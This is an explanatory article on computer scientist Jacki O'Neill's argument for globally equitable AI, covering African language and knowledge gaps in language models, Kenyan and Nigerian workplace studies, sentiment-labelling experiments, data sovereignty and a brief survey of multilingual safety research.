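# Jacki O'Neill on globally equitable and responsible AI from Africa

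## Who is Jacki O'Neill, and what is "globally equitable AI"?

Jacki O'Neill is a computer scientist and ethnographer, and the founding director of Microsoft Research Africa in Nairobi, Kenya. Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. Much of her recent work is about generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on vast amounts of text to process and produce language.

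"Globally equitable AI" is O'Neill's name for AI that works well for people in all regions and that people in all regions help to shape. She is concerned with the gap between the Global North, loosely the richer and mostly Western countries, and the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. O'Neill thinks current AI serves Africa badly because it is built mostly on the data and assumptions of the English-speaking Global North. She believes African people, languages and knowledge have to shape the technology from the start.

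### Career and laboratory

O'Neill grew up in Plymouth, a dockyard and naval town in south-west England that lost much of its industry in the 1980s. She told ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, that this decline influenced her later research. Her school had one computer, and only pupils who also had one at home could take computer science. She studied psychology at Manchester, worked in the city's libraries as they began to computerise, then did a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in human-computer interaction.

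Her first research post was at a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge. Xerox closed it within six months, and O'Neill moved to another of the company's laboratories in Grenoble, France. From 2009 she also worked for Xerox in India, where she set up an ethnographic research team. She then joined the Technology for Emerging Markets group at Microsoft Research India in Bangalore. For about five years she worked with the city's auto-rickshaw drivers on tools to help them understand their loans.

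The Nairobi laboratory was O'Neill's idea. In 2019 Microsoft was setting up software engineering centres in Nairobi and Lagos but doing very little research in Africa. O'Neill also had a family reason to go, because her children are Cameroonian, as she said on Microsoft Research's podcast *What's Your Story* (2024). She visited both centres around the end of February 2020, chose Nairobi, won funding in March and moved there in September. The laboratory began as the Microsoft Africa Research Institute (MARI) and had taken its present name by May 2024.

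She put the research laboratory inside the engineering centre to keep research close to products. That location has since become uncertain. In October 2026, *Microsoft's Nairobi Engineering Hub Closes, Puts 400 Jobs at Risk* (Wakoba, 2026) reported that fewer than 10 of the centre's roughly 400 employees might remain. *Kenya* (allAfrica, 2026) described a partial closure and quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying the company "remains committed to Kenya". At that point Microsoft had not said whether the changes would affect the laboratory.

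According to Microsoft Research, ACM's special interest group on computer-human interaction (SIGCHI) gave O'Neill its Societal Impact Award on April 14, 2026, at the CHI conference in Barcelona. The award is one of her field's main honours.

### What an ethnographer does

Ethnographers study people by spending time among them and watching what they do. O'Neill trained in a branch of ethnography that looks very closely at the mundane, such as how a person does an ordinary task at work. She told ACM ByteCast that larger themes like power and gender matter too, but that someone designing a tool for a job first has to know in detail how people do that job. She also uses interviews, though people rarely mention everyday difficulties in them because those difficulties have become routine.

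Her example comes from Xerox, where customers complained that an expensive production printer handled colour badly, and nobody at the company knew why. O'Neill's team watched print shop staff at work, and then the graphic designers who sent them jobs. Both groups thought about colour visually, but the printer's colour management was technical, and they could not use it as its engineers had intended. The team took some of those engineers along, and one concluded that ten years of improving the algorithm had been the wrong project because nobody could use the result. The engineers then worked on letting people adjust colour in everyday language.

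O'Neill's later argument about AI follows the same pattern. She judges a system by what happens when a particular person tries to work with it, and she distrusts software that reflects only the organisation's view of the work. This approach also led her to think that language was only part of Africa's problem with AI. The small African businesses her team studied worked in English but still had problems that she traced to the models' training data.

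In India, she also came to doubt the label given to her work, "ICT4D" (information and communication technologies for development), the field that designs technology for poorer countries. She had previously designed tools for low-paid workers in Europe and the United States, and nobody had called that development. She therefore set up MARI as an applied research centre where African and Microsoft interests overlap, and she expects its work to be relevant worldwide. For example, she thinks the Global North could learn about the downsides of automating too much from the importance that small African businesses place on personal relationships.

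O'Neill told the Microsoft Research podcast that she would love to help Microsoft's African market grow, so her case for equity is also a case for her laboratory and, to some extent, for her employer's sales. That is a reason to look for evidence from outside Microsoft, though not to reject her case.

### The main texts

O'Neill's fullest statement in her own words is her *Keynote* at the 2024 Microsoft Research Forum, "Building Globally Equitable AI". In it, she tries to persuade researchers and developers that a shortage of African data is a central problem of generative AI. The two podcast interviews, also from 2024, are more loosely worded and deal mostly with her career, but they contain some of her clearest remarks on data and knowledge.

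*Navigating AI revolution to advance Africa's labour landscape* (O'Neill, 2024) is an opinion article on jobs, published in the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard* on April 16, 2024. O'Neill expects AI to take over some routine clerical work and to create other jobs. She asks governments to invest in education and retraining and to protect workers' rights. One paragraph discusses African participation in building AI. In it, she calls for high-quality African material in the training data and for models fluent in African languages, in speech as well as text.

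The longest text, *AI and the Future of Work in Africa* (O'Neill, Marivate, Glover and colleagues, 2024), is a white paper that grew out of a workshop in Nairobi on November 3, 2023. The organising committee included people from Microsoft, the University of Pretoria, the South African AI company Lelapa AI, the African Union's development agency NEPAD, the Mastercard Foundation and Oxford University. The paper lists more than 70 authors, and a different group wrote each of its four main parts, on the economy, jobs and skills, workers' perspectives, and AI platforms for Africa. Its recommendations may therefore not all be O'Neill's personal views.

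The white paper also does not independently confirm the keynote. Parts of its introduction match the talk almost word for word, and it cites the talk for its account of how generative AI fails small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria.

*Building AI that works for everyone starts with language*, a company feature by Ray from April 7, 2026, presents seven Microsoft projects. It quotes O'Neill, who says that useful AI must respond to "what people mean, not just what they say", and that meaning depends on a community's culture. The rest of the article is Microsoft's account.

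### Old and new divides

The digital divide is inequality in who can use digital technology and benefit from it. In the keynote, O'Neill distinguishes three levels of this divide: access to the technology, the skills and knowledge to use it, and the ability to turn that use into results people want. For instance, a farmer may own a phone and know how to search for advice but have no means of acting on it.

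Generative AI, in her account, adds three more divides:

- **The AI divide** is inequality in who gets to create, deploy and benefit from AI, and it depends on social and economic conditions.
- **The data divide** is unequal representation in the training data and in the work that shapes a model further. That work includes labelling, in which people tag examples for the model to learn from, and reinforcement learning, in which training rewards preferred answers.
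- **The compute divide** is unequal access to the large numbers of specialised chips that developers need to build, train and run these models.

O'Neill thinks that conversational AI narrows the older digital divide, mainly because people can type or speak a request in ordinary language, without learning a program's menus or even knowing which program to open. She compares the change to the arrival of the graphical user interface. It matters most to small firms, which would once have needed machine-learning specialists to use AI but can now use a general-purpose chatbot for little or no money. Many of these firms have no accountant or designer, and O'Neill suggested on the Microsoft Research podcast that they might soon have something like one on a phone.

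The gain in access is smaller. Many AI tools run on smartphones, but users have to pay for mobile data. Developers are also creating health and agriculture services that work on feature phones, which are simpler and cheaper, without a data connection on the user's side. O'Neill said in 2024 that it was too early to judge the results firmly, although early research on small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria suggested that those who started using the tools got value from them.

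It is unclear how far the older divide has narrowed. O'Neill, Marivate and colleagues are more cautious than the keynote. They cite an estimate by the mobile industry association GSMA that 348 million people in Africa have no access to an internet-enabled phone, and they note that five of the ten most expensive countries for mobile data are African. They write that generative AI is largely out of reach for workers without smartphones or data, and for many with limited literacy. An easy interface does little to help people who cannot access it. Ray, drawing on the more recent *2025 AI Diffusion Report*, writes that AI tools gained over 1.2 billion users within three years, but that the rate of use in the Global North is almost double that in the Global South.

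The three newer divides remain because a chat window only changes how people access a model. The same companies still decide what the model is for, choose the text it learns from and control the chips. O'Neill, Marivate and colleagues warn that if models remain expensive to develop, African countries could become more dependent on foreign firms even as more Africans use the products.

The keynote focuses on the data divide. Ray reports that English accounts for half of all online content, and that fewer than 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have enough digital presence to significantly influence today's LLMs. Most African languages are therefore "low-resource", meaning that models have little digital text or speech to learn them from. Ray also reports that people use AI less where local languages have little digital content, even after adjusting for income and connectivity. Other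 differences between countries could explain this correlation, but it suggests that phones and cheap mobile data alone would not close the gap in AI use.

O'Neill sees a second problem, which concerns knowledge. She told the Microsoft Research podcast that much of the data about Africa comes from organisations that record poverty, disease and forced migration, and that there is far less on creativity, wealth or innovation. She expected models to become quite good in time even at smaller languages such as Luo, which is spoken in Kenya. But a model that merely put English content into Luo would not necessarily be what Luo speakers want. Some of the language failures described in the 2024 texts may be out of date, because newer models have replaced GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but the objection about knowledge does not depend on models making language errors.

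The data divide also affects responsible AI, the principles and practices meant to make AI fair, safe and accountable. O'Neill pointed out in the same interview that much of this work relies on language. Developers who use a list of English words cannot simply translate it, and have to find the right words and tone in each language.

### The argument in outline

Put together from these texts, O'Neill's case runs as follows:

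1. Generative models depend on their training data, and most of that data comes from the English-speaking Global North.
2. As a result, the models represent African languages and knowledge poorly, and they make more mistakes when people use them for work in African settings.
3. People whom earlier technology excluded stand to gain a great deal from AI, but these mistakes make it less useful to them. Its spread may therefore deepen existing inequality, even where access improves.
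4. Later repairs are unlikely to work well if developers did not design for diverse settings from the beginning. O'Neill names two such repairs: fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents and bases its answer on them.
5. African people should therefore take part in building AI from the outset, and they should do so now, while its direction is still open to change.

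If the claim about later repairs is false, a company could build a general model in the United States, adapt it for Kenya afterwards and still serve Kenyans well. African participation might then be desirable for fairness, but not necessary for good performance. The keynote has only one sentence on the claim and no experiment to support it. O'Neill came closer to a reason in the ACM ByteCast interview, where she said that machine-learning teams make many important decisions about a model long before any designer sees it, and that by then it is too late to change them. This is plausible and fits what she saw at Xerox, but it does not show how much a good repair could achieve.

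"Equitable" also refers to more than how well AI performs. O'Neill told ByteCast that she would not call it progress if people in the Global North could see a doctor while people in the Global South had to rely on generative AI. She wants AI to support health workers, so even an accurate medical chatbot in every African language would fail her standard if it replaced them.

The form participation would take is less settled. The white paper uses the term "Africa-centric AI" for AI designed, developed, tested and deployed with African contexts in mind, beginning with the choice of problem. O'Neill, Marivate and colleagues link it to data sovereignty, a community's or country's control over how others collect, use and reward its data. They ask whether African data should go into existing models from the Global North or whether Africans should build and train their own, and suggest the latter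 as one possible solution. O'Neill has raised both options in interviews. On the Microsoft podcast, she described a project with the Indian government to gather data from each region of India for training OpenAI's models, and wondered whether African countries might do something similar. On ByteCast, she mentioned a colleague's suggestion that there could one day be African models, much as there are models for call centres or healthcare, and said she had no easy solution.

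## Whose language, knowledge and values do AI systems encode?

O'Neill starts from the claim that a model takes on the viewpoint of the text it learns from. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. It learns well what those documents cover often, but its answers about what they leave out are guesses. The viewpoint enters at several stages, mostly without anyone choosing it.

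### How training data carries a viewpoint

Knowledge must be recorded digitally before an AI system can be trained on it. In *AI and the Future of Work in Africa*, O'Neill, Marivate and colleagues point out that many African sources are not digitised or not online, and that many communities pass on knowledge by word of mouth. Even when African material is online, they write, it is less likely to be included in training sets and makes up a small share of them. OpenAI declared only four African languages in the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model: Swahili, Afrikaans, Kinyarwanda and Igbo.

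It also matters who wrote the material. The white paper distinguishes data "from Africa" from data "about Africa", which often comes from foreign universities and the kind of aid organisations O'Neill has in mind. An aid agency might describe a Kenyan county by its poverty rate and its distance from a clinic, while a local newspaper would cover its football team and land disputes. Both could be accurate, but a model that learned only from the agency would describe the county as an outsider does. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) cites older research on the same pattern, which found that people who live elsewhere write much of the location-tagged content about a place, and that volunteer-made maps follow population density and wealth more than need. The paper does not claim that today's models learned from those datasets.

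Labelling and feedback come next, and they depend on what the people judging the answers know. Someone who knows nothing about Kenya cannot tell a correct answer about Kenya from one that only sounds right. Some of this work happens in Kenya, but a Kenyan worker who must follow a foreign company's instructions is partly applying that company's idea of a good answer.

In the last stage, when the model writes its answer, it gives each possible next word a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A word's probability is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the words. If the only options were an American legal source with a score of 3 and a Kenyan one with a score of 1, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, uses the formula as a metaphor for how AI flattens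 culture by favouring what is statistically common over what is appropriate. The formula only converts scores that come from training, so it is not biased in itself. Mentioning Kenya in the question should raise the Kenyan score, but not by much if the model has seen few Kenyan sources. The model still answers, filling the gap with something that looks likely, which is why O'Neill expects more "hallucination", or invented content, where African data is scarce.

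O'Neill's 2024 keynote includes an example of how these stages might combine. She quoted a Kenyan lawyer who said that AI tools cited American authors even when the user asked specifically about Kenya, although Kenyan authors had "done the actual work". Some of that work may be hard for software to read. A partner at a Kenyan law firm told Abdulhamid and colleagues that AI tools had missed a scanned court case that changed how a statute should be interpreted. A scan is an image, and someone has to convert it to text before a model can learn from it. American legal writing is plentiful, in English and already digital. A labeller who did not know Kenyan law might then prefer a fluent answer with American citations, and the model would learn to give more answers like it.

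This explanation is likely, but nobody has confirmed it by tracing the lawyer's answers back through a model's training. The lawyer was working in English, though, so a model with better Swahili would not have helped, and the case is an example of what O'Neill calls AI's "knowledge problem".

### Small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria

The workplace examples in O'Neill's keynote come from her laboratory's research on small and medium-sized businesses, which Abdulhamid and colleagues published in full in October 2026. Between July and October 2023, they interviewed 27 people from 21 businesses, 18 of them in Kenya and nine in Nigeria. They interviewed 20 people individually and the other seven, all from one law firm, as a group, so all the lawyers in the study were colleagues. Everyone had used generative AI for work at least three times a week over the previous six months. The interviews were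 in English and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes. O'Neill, the fourth author, joined a few interviews but did not help with the coding.

The tools were most useful for first drafts. One person at the law firm wanted to tell a client, without sounding rude, that his fees were four months late. A sales lead with dyslexia used ChatGPT for most emails because it made the English more professional. A financial consultant said two-hour tasks now took 30 or 40 minutes. An architectural designer came up with as many good ideas in one session as previously in two or three. A Nigerian business adviser with a weekly radio programme asked ChatGPT for topics and looked for real cases among Hausa speakers to illustrate them.

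The failures were often about local detail:

- **Speech.** The head of an outdoor recreation company found that a voice tool could pronounce "Nairobi", "London" and "Everest" but not smaller Kenyan place names. Another company head cloned her voice for training videos and got a British or American accent.
- **Images.** A request for a Black man on a hike produced what the same outdoor company head described as "a black face and white man's hair".
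- **Local facts.** A member of the law firm asked for the creation story of the Meru, a people of central Kenya. The tool gave a different version each time she corrected it, and she had no way to know which to believe.

Participants corrected some of these errors by adding detail to their requests or by trying another tool. They also checked drafts before clients saw them, which Abdulhamid and colleagues call "release work". At the law firm, a librarian checked legislation against the official gazette. AI therefore saves the time it cuts from drafting minus the time spent on checking and repair, which take longer when a tool knows little about the place. The head of the outdoor company paid for one tool for a month and then gave up on it.

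The study has no comparison group outside Africa, so it is hard to say how many of these problems were specifically African. Participants complained about invented references, dead links and ChatGPT's information stopping in September 2021, but American users had the same problems in 2023, so these were plainly not specific to Africa. The problems with accents, images and Kenyan law are better evidence for what Abdulhamid, Nyairo and O'Neill (2024), in *Working with Generative AI*, proposed to call "regional bias". The sample also left out people who had tried AI and stopped early, and interviews in English probably missed problems in other languages.

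A survey from outside Microsoft gives some idea of how common such problems are. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, who work at the research company YUX Design, questioned 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. "Alignment debt" is their term for the extra work people have to do when an AI system does not fit their circumstances. They asked respondents to tick the problems they had with AI tools and sorted the answers into four types. Among the 385 people they could score, the results were:

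| Type of problem | Share reporting it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | 51.9% | Misunderstands accent or language, lacks cultural awareness |
| Infrastructural | 43.1% | Needs a stronger signal, loads slowly |
| Epistemic | 33.8% | Gives wrong answers, does not list sources |
| Interaction | 14.0% | User struggles to write prompts |

These figures support O'Neill most clearly on language. Misunderstood accents or language bothered 29.0% of respondents, and a lack of cultural awareness bothered 21.2%. Only 9.2% complained of wrong answers. That may mean the knowledge problem is smaller than she thinks, or that people often fail to notice it. About 85% of respondents checked AI answers against another source, including 91.5% of those with epistemic problems and 80.8% of the rest.

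Oyemike and colleagues also write that every person they scored had at least one type of problem. This is largely because they did not score people who had ticked only the privacy option or "other". They recruited people through social media advertising and sharing through networks, and 95% of the sample was under 35. They suspect that older and less educated people have more trouble. Like the business study, the survey has no comparison group outside Africa.

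### WhatsApp messages from Nairobi

O'Neill's laboratory has tested language more directly, using messages from two WhatsApp support groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi's informal settlements. A medical facilitator ran the groups, and the researchers wanted software that could, for instance, alert the facilitator to negative messages. Members wrote in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang that blends the two with other local languages. They often mixed these in one sentence (code-mixing) and added emojis and abbreviations.

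*Language Patterns and Behaviour of the Peer Supporters in Multilingual Healthcare Conversational Forums* (Mondal, Bali and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to build a tool that would recognise the sentiment of each message, and how hard this was with the language technology of the time. O'Neill, a co-author, said in the keynote that even the best multilingual models did so poorly after fine-tuning that the team stopped work. The project looked possible again after OpenAI released GPT-4.

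In *Beyond Metrics*, Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared seven models, including GPT-4. They asked each model to label 3,719 messages as positive, negative or neutral and to explain why. They scored the labels with a weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Mistral-7b, a small open model, scored highest, just ahead of GPT-4, and Llama-2-70b scored lowest.

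The ranking is a poor measure of understanding, because human annotators had labelled 3,501 of the messages neutral. A program that answered "neutral" every time would be right 94% of the time and score about 0.91. Mistral-7b was best at classifying neutral messages, most of them in English, while the two GPT-4 versions were better at classifying the rare negative ones, most of which contained Swahili or code-mixing.

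The models' explanations, which Ochieng and colleagues read closely for 261 messages, were more revealing. One message asked, in a mixture of English and Swahili, how a meeting had gone. All seven models correctly called it neutral, but only the two GPT-4 versions translated it properly, and most of the others treated it as a greeting. Another message meant "If you are not in school, stay there". In that chat it was a put-down, implying that someone who was not in school had no business joining the discussion. Both GPT-4 versions translated it correctly but called it neutral advice. Three weaker models labelled it negative, but for the wrong reasons, and one misread it as saying that the school was closed.

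GPT-4 therefore got the language right but missed the social meaning. This is some of the best evidence for O'Neill's distinction between language and knowledge, though it is only one message. The models also failed to recognise an English chain message of the "send this to everyone you love" kind, so the problem was not limited to African messages.

The follow-up, *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), came out in August 2025 and appeared at the AfricaNLP workshop in 2026. Two Kenyans in their early twenties labeled 6,197 messages from the same groups and agreed on all but 76. One disputed message said that people cannot see the future but God can, which one annotator read as a plain remark and the other as reassurance. About 25% of the agreed messages were positive or negative, compared with 6% in the earlier paper. The new set included shorter messages and the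 annotators had new instructions, but the size of the change shows how much a "correct" label depends on who assigns it and how.

The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite 1,547 positive or negative messages so that the sentiment was reversed, and tested whether seven models would notice. They multiplied each model's F1 score by the share of messages for which it gave a valid label. Six of the seven were:

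| Model | Score on original messages | Score on reversed messages | Reversed messages labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.960 | 0.980 | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 0.940 | 0.786 | 99.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.940 | 0.466 | 47.6% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.910 | 0.441 | 47.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.892 | 0.466 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.783 | 0.349 | 37.6% |

Ochieng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was stable and the open models were fragile. Gemma's low score, however, comes mostly from missing labels. Dividing its score of 0.466 by its 47.6% coverage gives an F1 of about 0.98, so it was nearly always right when it gave a label. It gave no valid label for more than half the messages, and the experiment does not establish why.

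GPT-4 also had an advantage because it was tested on messages it had rewritten itself. Six people checked 50 of these messages and gave them only 0.68 out of 1 for naturalness. GPT-4 had often replaced the young people's shorthand with standard Swahili or English, which removed some of the difficulty the test was supposed to measure.

### Will better general models close the gap?

GPT-4's success is also the best argument against O'Neill. Her team used local messages, local annotators and models fine-tuned for the task, but the results were not good enough. GPT-4, a general model, then did much better without any fine-tuning, even though, according to O'Neill, its training data did not include Sheng. If general models keep improving in this way, African users might do well simply by waiting for the next one.

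Results for GPT-4's successors give this objection more support. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers 14 African languages and seven tasks. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, both released by 2025, did fairly well on average. Gemini identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Still, every model did better on average in English than in the African languages. Translation into African languages was harder, and results in Yoruba and Wolof were relatively poor. Stronger models have since replaced these two, so the gap may be smaller today.

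Adapting a model for Africa does not guarantee that it will do better. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared models as language tutors and found that those adapted to African languages did worse than the general models they were built on. The researchers suggest, reasonably, that the adapted models had trained on unsuitable material, including code and mathematics, and had not been adapted for the task, which was teaching English speakers.

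Even if the trend continued, several problems would remain, including cost. Models process text in tokens (words or parts of words), and companies usually charge by the token. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), Swahili needs between 1.3 and 2.0 times as many tokens as English, depending on the model's tokeniser, the component that divides up the text. Amharic, which has its own script, needs between 2.5 and 9.7 times as many. A more capable model with the same tokeniser would be just as expensive to use in Amharic. Developers choose the tokeniser before training, and fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged, so it is an example of the early decisions that O'Neill says are hard to repair. A large company can still fix the problem in a new model if it wants to. Google's Gemma 4, for example, has the lowest figure for Amharic.

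Knowledge is a separate issue from language. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tests models' knowledge of African cultures. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 78.7% of the questions correctly in English and 76.3% in African languages, so the language of the question made little difference. On two other tests, it scored 90% and 94% in English and more than ten points lower in African languages. The cultural questions may have been harder, but the pattern is what one would expect from O'Neill's argument, since a model can handle a language and still lack the knowledge to answer. The gap between general and African knowledge was wider in the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gemini had evidently learned more about African cultures, so general progress in AI helps with knowledge as well.

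It is hard to know how "general" that progress is. Ochieng and colleagues note that English made up 93% of GPT-3's training data, but Oyemike and colleagues write that developers have not published comparable figures for later proprietary models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether newer models improved because companies collected more African text, which would support O'Neill's demand for better data, or because the models were bigger and learned more from the same text, which would support her critics.

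A better model also cannot learn about a court case that exists only on paper, or a history nobody has written down. AI can make it much cheaper to scan pages and transcribe recordings, but people still have to decide what to record and whether to share it. Speech poses a similar problem. In 2024 O'Neill said that speech models were further behind than text models and often could not handle code-mixing.

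### The weaker evidence on values

The evidence on values is weaker than the evidence on language or knowledge. The put-down about school tested whether a model knew a Kenyan social norm. A model's values are what it favours when several answers are reasonable. If a young Kenyan asks whether to save her first salary or pay a cousin's school fees, a model could know Kenyan family obligations well and still advise her to put her own savings first.

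O'Neill, Marivate and colleagues believe that existing AI often has a Western outlook. In *AI and the Future of Work in Africa*, they associate this outlook with individualism and automation, and recommend more attention to communities and to creating jobs. They do not test any models for these preferences, but Oyemike and colleagues cite studies in which models' answers to questions about values often resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

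*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), a survey O'Neill co-authored, gives reasons for caution about such studies. It reviewed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used stand-ins, such as a person's country or a particular topic like food. Values were among the few aspects of culture that researchers had examined, but the methods were not robust, so a small change to the test could change the result.

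Mwesigwa objects to the way many studies measure culture. They rely on the World Values Survey or on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored societies on six scales, such as individualism against collectivism. A single score for Kenya hides the differences between a Luo grandmother and a Nairobi software engineer, and it implies that culture is fixed. Mwesigwa would rather ask when culture matters in a situation than what a country's culture is. This approach would probably give a fairer test, though he does not describe one in detail.

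Adilazuarda and colleagues also found too few studies of what happens when people use an application that misrepresents their culture. The small-business research is one such study, but its participants mostly talked about accents, hair and case law, and much less about the values the tools seemed to reflect.

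## Who should decide what responsible AI means for Africa?

Somebody has to decide which answers an AI model should treat as good, fair or harmful, even though researchers cannot yet measure a model's values well. The companies that train the models now make most of these decisions, and few of those companies are African. O'Neill and her co-authors want Africans to have more say over the rules for AI and over the data and work that go into it.

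### Regional bias and "Western" values

In her 2024 keynote, *Building Globally Equitable AI*, O'Neill said that regional bias "goes way beyond demographic biases like race", although race makes it worse. Demographic bias means treating groups within a society differently, and developers have standard tests for it. For example, they might check that a recruitment tool gives similar scores to Black and white Americans with similar CVs. A tool could pass that test and still have no information about Kenyan schools or employers, in which case it might mark down Kenyan applicants of every race. O'Neill's point is that AI lacks knowledge of whole continents, and balancing groups inside one country does not supply it.

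*AI and the Future of Work in Africa*, the 2024 white paper, extends the criticism from knowledge to values. The group that wrote its section on workers traces AI's Western outlook to the people in the Global North who conceive and build it, and associates that outlook with short-term commercial success as well as individualism and automation. It is unclear how much of this is O'Neill's own view, because the paper and Microsoft's page for it, *White Paper on AI and the Future of Work in Africa*, do not name the group's members. O'Neill does not contrast communal African values with individualist Western ones in her keynote or her newspaper article.

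Under the heading "Communal Focus Over Individualism", the workers' group asks for models that balance the needs of communities and individuals, a milder request than the heading suggests. For ideas, the group recommends Sabelo Mhlambi's ethical framework for AI and the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The framework is based on ubuntu, the southern African idea that people become who they are through their relations with others. The charter gives rights to peoples as well as individuals and also lists duties.

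The group does not describe how a chatbot built on these ideas would behave. The ideas apply most clearly to decisions about data, where a community might decide together whether to share its recordings. The community would still need rules for disagreement. For example, if village elders agree to have local remedies recorded, a healer who objects needs some way to refuse.

The recommendation to put job creation before efficiency has a firmer basis. According to the white paper, 10 to 12 million young Africans enter the labour market each year, but there are only about 3 million formal jobs for them. Around 85% of employment is informal, such as street vending or taxi driving. In those conditions, a tool that lets one clerk do the work of three does serious social harm, and the group would prefer tools that help a vendor run her business. But firms choose their own software, and many will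 automate if it saves money. Governments would probably need subsidies, public purchasing or laws to change that.

### Power over research, work and data

The white paper's contributors want Africans to lead AI research and policy. When they wrote, Senegal was the only African country among the 29 members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body that promotes responsible AI. They ask for an African-owned research agenda, better-funded postgraduate study and incentives for trained researchers to stay. They also want social scientists and designers to play a central role, because they doubt that engineers alone will solve problems of inclusion.

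O'Neill made a similar demand of governments in her newspaper article, writing that African policymakers must "proactively shape regulations". She cited the gig economy as a warning, because its digital platforms centralised control and left many workers without security or benefits. The African Union's AI strategy was still in preparation when the white paper appeared, and the Union's Executive Council endorsed it in July 2024. The strategy favours an Africa-centric, development-focused approach, but it does not bind member states, which have to pass their own laws and find the funding.

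The workers' group wants unions and works councils to negotiate over AI, and new collectives to do the same for informal workers. It also wants workers to be able to choose which tasks they hand over to AI, noting that people want less drudgery but do not necessarily want to be creative all day. Most African workers are informal, so the collectives would matter most, but the group gives no example of one that has bargained over AI.

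Another group of contributors discusses data labellers. They cite a 2023 *TIME* investigation, which found that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Africans were therefore already doing safety work, but a foreign company defined what was toxic. If Kenya alone raised its labour standards, the jobs could move to a country with weaker ones. The contributors therefore want global standards as well as voluntary schemes such as the Fairwork AI Principles. A company in the Global North that adopts these principles writes them into its contracts, so all its suppliers have to meet the same minimum conditions.

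The proposals on data sovereignty start from the workers' group's fear that generative AI could become "the next extractive industry". Foreign companies have long taken raw materials out of Africa, and AI developers train models on huge amounts of online text without crediting or paying the people who wrote it. This gives Africans little reason to contribute more. In 2022 the African Union adopted a data policy framework that treats data as a strategic asset and calls for a fair distribution of its benefits. The group also mentions Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that has developed a way for indigenous communities to keep control of their data, and the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who has proposed an economy in which AI companies recognise and reward contributors.

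Nobody has a good way to work out what one recording is worth to a model trained on billions of documents. Community control over recordings also conflicts with O'Neill's wish for better representation. If a Luo community charges for its recordings, a company that expects little revenue from Luo speakers may leave the recordings out, and its model will stay poor at Luo. The model may improve if the community gives the recordings away, but then the company alone decides what to build with them and what to charge. Public money could ease this conflict by paying contributors directly, though someone would still have to negotiate the terms on which companies use the recordings.

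### Where should the models be built?

The white paper leaves open whether Africans should add their data to models from the Global North or build their own. Adding data costs African institutions much less. Their users also benefit from everything else the model has learned, such as medicine or programming, and from each new version. But they depend on a foreign company, which decides how much of the data to use, how to price the product and whether to keep supporting a language. A community that changes its mind about sharing its data also has little recourse, because removing particular material from a trained model is difficult.

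Building models in Africa would give developers control over each model's purpose, data and early technical choices, such as the tokeniser. It would also create skilled jobs and make it easier to credit contributors. According to the white paper, the obstacles are cost, computing capacity, unreliable power and a lack of investor confidence. One advantage it identifies is that countries like Kenya, where renewable sources supply more than 90% of the energy, could host large computing centres with lower emissions. But a data centre in Kenya would not give Kenyans control if a foreign company owned it and the models running on it.

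African universities can already build smaller models. Whitehead (2026), in *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages*, reported that the University of Cape Town's computer science department had introduced a publicly available language model called MzansiLM. A university's model can be useful for research and narrow tasks without matching the general ability of the largest commercial systems.

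The contributors also mention a compromise in which African developers add their own models to an existing base model. This is cheaper than starting from scratch and lets them manage their own data. But O'Neill has doubts about repairing models later, and if she is right, African models added to an American base model would inherit many of its faults.

For most uses the compromise still looks like the practical choice, particularly with an open-weight base model that its maker cannot withdraw. Some ability to train models in Africa would be valuable even if those models were weaker, because a government with an alternative can ask a foreign supplier for better terms.

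### Safety in African languages

O'Neill has said little about AI safety. Her keynote covers invented answers and stereotypes, but not deliberate misuse or loss of control over AI. An earlier version of her Microsoft profile, *Jacki O'Neill*, described her team as committed to "multi-lingual, multi-cultural, safe AI", but did not explain what "safe" meant. The current profile describes the laboratory's aim as linguistically and culturally appropriate AI. Her most specific remark on safety is about translating lists of English words. Other researchers have produced most of the evidence on whether safety work neglects African languages.

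Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", sorted the papers by hand and dropped the 28% that were not about LLM safety. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied, while all the other papers did.

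The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the search would have missed a study of hate speech in Hausa that never used the word "safety". But Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine-learning conferences. They also looked at 24 leading models with published reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and testing.

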